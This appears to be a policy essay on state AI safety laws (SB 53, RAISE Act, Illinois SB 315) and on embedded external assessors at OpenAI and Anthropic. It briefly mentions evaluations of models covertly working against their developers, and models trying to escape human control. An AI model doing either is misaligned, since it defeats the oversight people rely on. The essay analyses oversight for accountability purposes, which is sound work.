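New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 went further than California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), praised it for requiring reasonable safeguards and barring companies from releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. The bill would also have required companies to designate senior staff to ensure compliance. Later amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53, so it now relies mainly on published frameworks and on incident reports due within 72 hours.

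Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, imposes similar duties but also requires a yearly audit by an independent auditor, starting in 2028. An auditor who returns each year could notice that a team named in last year's file is gone and ask who does its work now. This would improve on a published document, provided that the audit covers how the company organises its safety work and that someone outside the company reads the result.

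### When a company has to tell anyone

SB 53 gives companies 30 days to publish any material change to their framework, along with a justification. Whether a reorganisation counts as a material change depends on how the company worded the framework. If it wrote that a team called Preparedness tests every model for biological risks, it can hardly dissolve that team without revising the framework, whereas a company that wrote that "relevant experts" run the tests can move those experts anywhere.

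Companies have a reason to choose the vaguer wording, because a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. The state's attorney general enforces the penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the top category, so the publicity might hurt more than the fine. ZwillGen, another law firm, says companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security.

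Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) measured SB 53 against ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment. It also discusses whether a law based on disclosure is enough for catastrophic risk. Disclosure helps visibility but does much less for independence, since a company can publish an accurate account of a weak oversight arrangement.

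SB 53 may help individual employees more than safety units. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists whistleblower protections among the law's main provisions. These cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a description that clearly fits someone in a safety unit. After the unit is absorbed, the description may fit less clearly for an engineer who spends one day a week on safety tests. Other Californian law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries safety staff is legal.

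In an early case, OpenAI divided the work of its Preparedness team about seven months after SB 53 took effect, so the law evidently does not stop a company from reorganizing a unit. OpenAI kept testing for dangerous abilities, at least in cybersecurity. We would expect this if the law protects the testing but not the team that does it, but OpenAI had been publishing a framework since 2023 and might have kept testing without the law.

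### An agreement that protects a committee

OpenAI also has obligations that apply to no other developer. When it changed its corporate structure in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for allowing the change. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the company's original plan, considers the most important to be the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security.

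The Delaware agreement also covers the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On paper, this gives the committee a power that neither Preparedness nor Safety Systems ever had.

By November 2026, OpenAI had divided Preparedness and closed Mission Alignment, but the committee still existed. This fits the sixth prediction, though the committee may also have survived because a board committee costs less than a department and seldom interferes with anyone's work. It is not known whether the committee has ever halted a release against the wishes of OpenAI's executives. Its members depend on someone inside OpenAI to tell them that a release is dangerous.

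### Schuett's case for internal auditors

Jonas Schuett proposes giving boards their own source of information. His 2022 paper applied the three lines model to AI companies, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) focuses on the third line, internal audit. Internal auditors would check whether model testing is adequate and whether anyone acts on the results, but they would not replace the people who do the testing.

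Internal auditors would be useful after a reorganisation because they can compare the old and new arrangements. They could look up how many objections the old unit raised in its last year and check what happened to similar objections after the staff moved. Schuett also wants developers to coordinate internal auditors with outside ones, since internal auditors know where the records are and outside auditors have less to fear from management.

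He acknowledges that auditing adds friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise a practice that does not work, which Wells Fargo's internal auditors failed to do. A developer could therefore have an internal audit function with perfect reporting lines and still learn very little from it.

### METR at Anthropic

Outside assessors are a newer idea. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed some of Anthropic's safety reports before it had staff in Anthropic's offices. In May 2026, it published a review of a section of one report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing,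 and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report as the two had discussed.

In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

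METR's first publications after this show how much redaction can matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covers how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and did so, which at least lets readers know how much they are taking on trust.

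Redaction did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An internal safety team might have said the same thing in a memo, but the public would probably never have seen it.

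### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September 2026. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower and differ between assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, selected models and training records | Cannot use what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
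| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, a handful of models, selected tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI, plus redactions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor training | Its researchers work with OpenAI's | Will publish some findings, mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

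Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It can bring prolonged disputes with executives directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. Judged by the four parts of independence, this is better access to the board than many internal safety teams are known to have.

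Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes "scoped rules of access", and Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits publicly. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and they bar OpenAI from asking Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

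The tightest limits are on access to employees and their messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

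### What the assessors could learn about a closed unit

A unit such as Preparedness produced test results, a view of how different dangers combined, and sometimes, presumably, objections. The assessors at OpenAI can replace only a little of this. Their first projects examine whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, which are important questions after the Hugging Face attack, but none of the four has the job of repeating the tests for biological weapons or assessing a model's overall risk.

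Staff objections are even harder for an assessor to report. Suppose a biologist who used to belong to the unit tells Apollo that a research leader overruled her before a launch. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or if Apollo found a document that established it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited the report's conclusions. The public would then know that something was missing, but not necessarily what. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since one employee's account of a dispute may be wrong, but the rule restricts the kind of evidence that would show whether the unit was integrated or decoupled.

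METR has more access at Anthropic, where it can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. But Anthropic is not known to have closed a safety unit, so this question has hardly come up at the company where assessors have the best access.

Companies still have a good reason to have assessors inside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Someone who tests only the finished product cannot see whether monitors cover every use of it, or how managers respond to an alarm. Closing or moving a safety unit changes those procedures, but the next model may still pass the same tests as the last.

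### Could the assessors become ceremonial too?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has too few people and strong social ties to AI companies, which it openly acknowledges, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. Anthropic's chief executive had compared the plan to regulators placing supervisors inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

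Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR has since disagreed with the company in public. The point about authority still holds, because none of these assessors can stop a launch. If a developer ended an agreement, the assessor's main remedy would be to tell the public. That might hurt a company that had advertised the arrangement, or public attention might fade within a week.

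Edelman's work suggests that if every respectable developer has assessors, their presence may gradually come to count as proof of safety, whatever they were allowed to examine. The lack of agreed tests increases this risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Until someone does, an audit may only give outside approval to means–ends decoupling.

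One remedy is for auditors to disclose how deep their audit went as well as what it concluded. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until it closed, launched an organisation called AVERI in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's founding paper defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on deep access. A judge or an attorney general could then ask what the auditor had been able to see before giving a company credit for having an auditor. Illinois will face this problem in 2028, when an auditor could either examine disputed launches and try the tests on a model with a known fault, or just confirm that the company has a framework and a person in charge of it.
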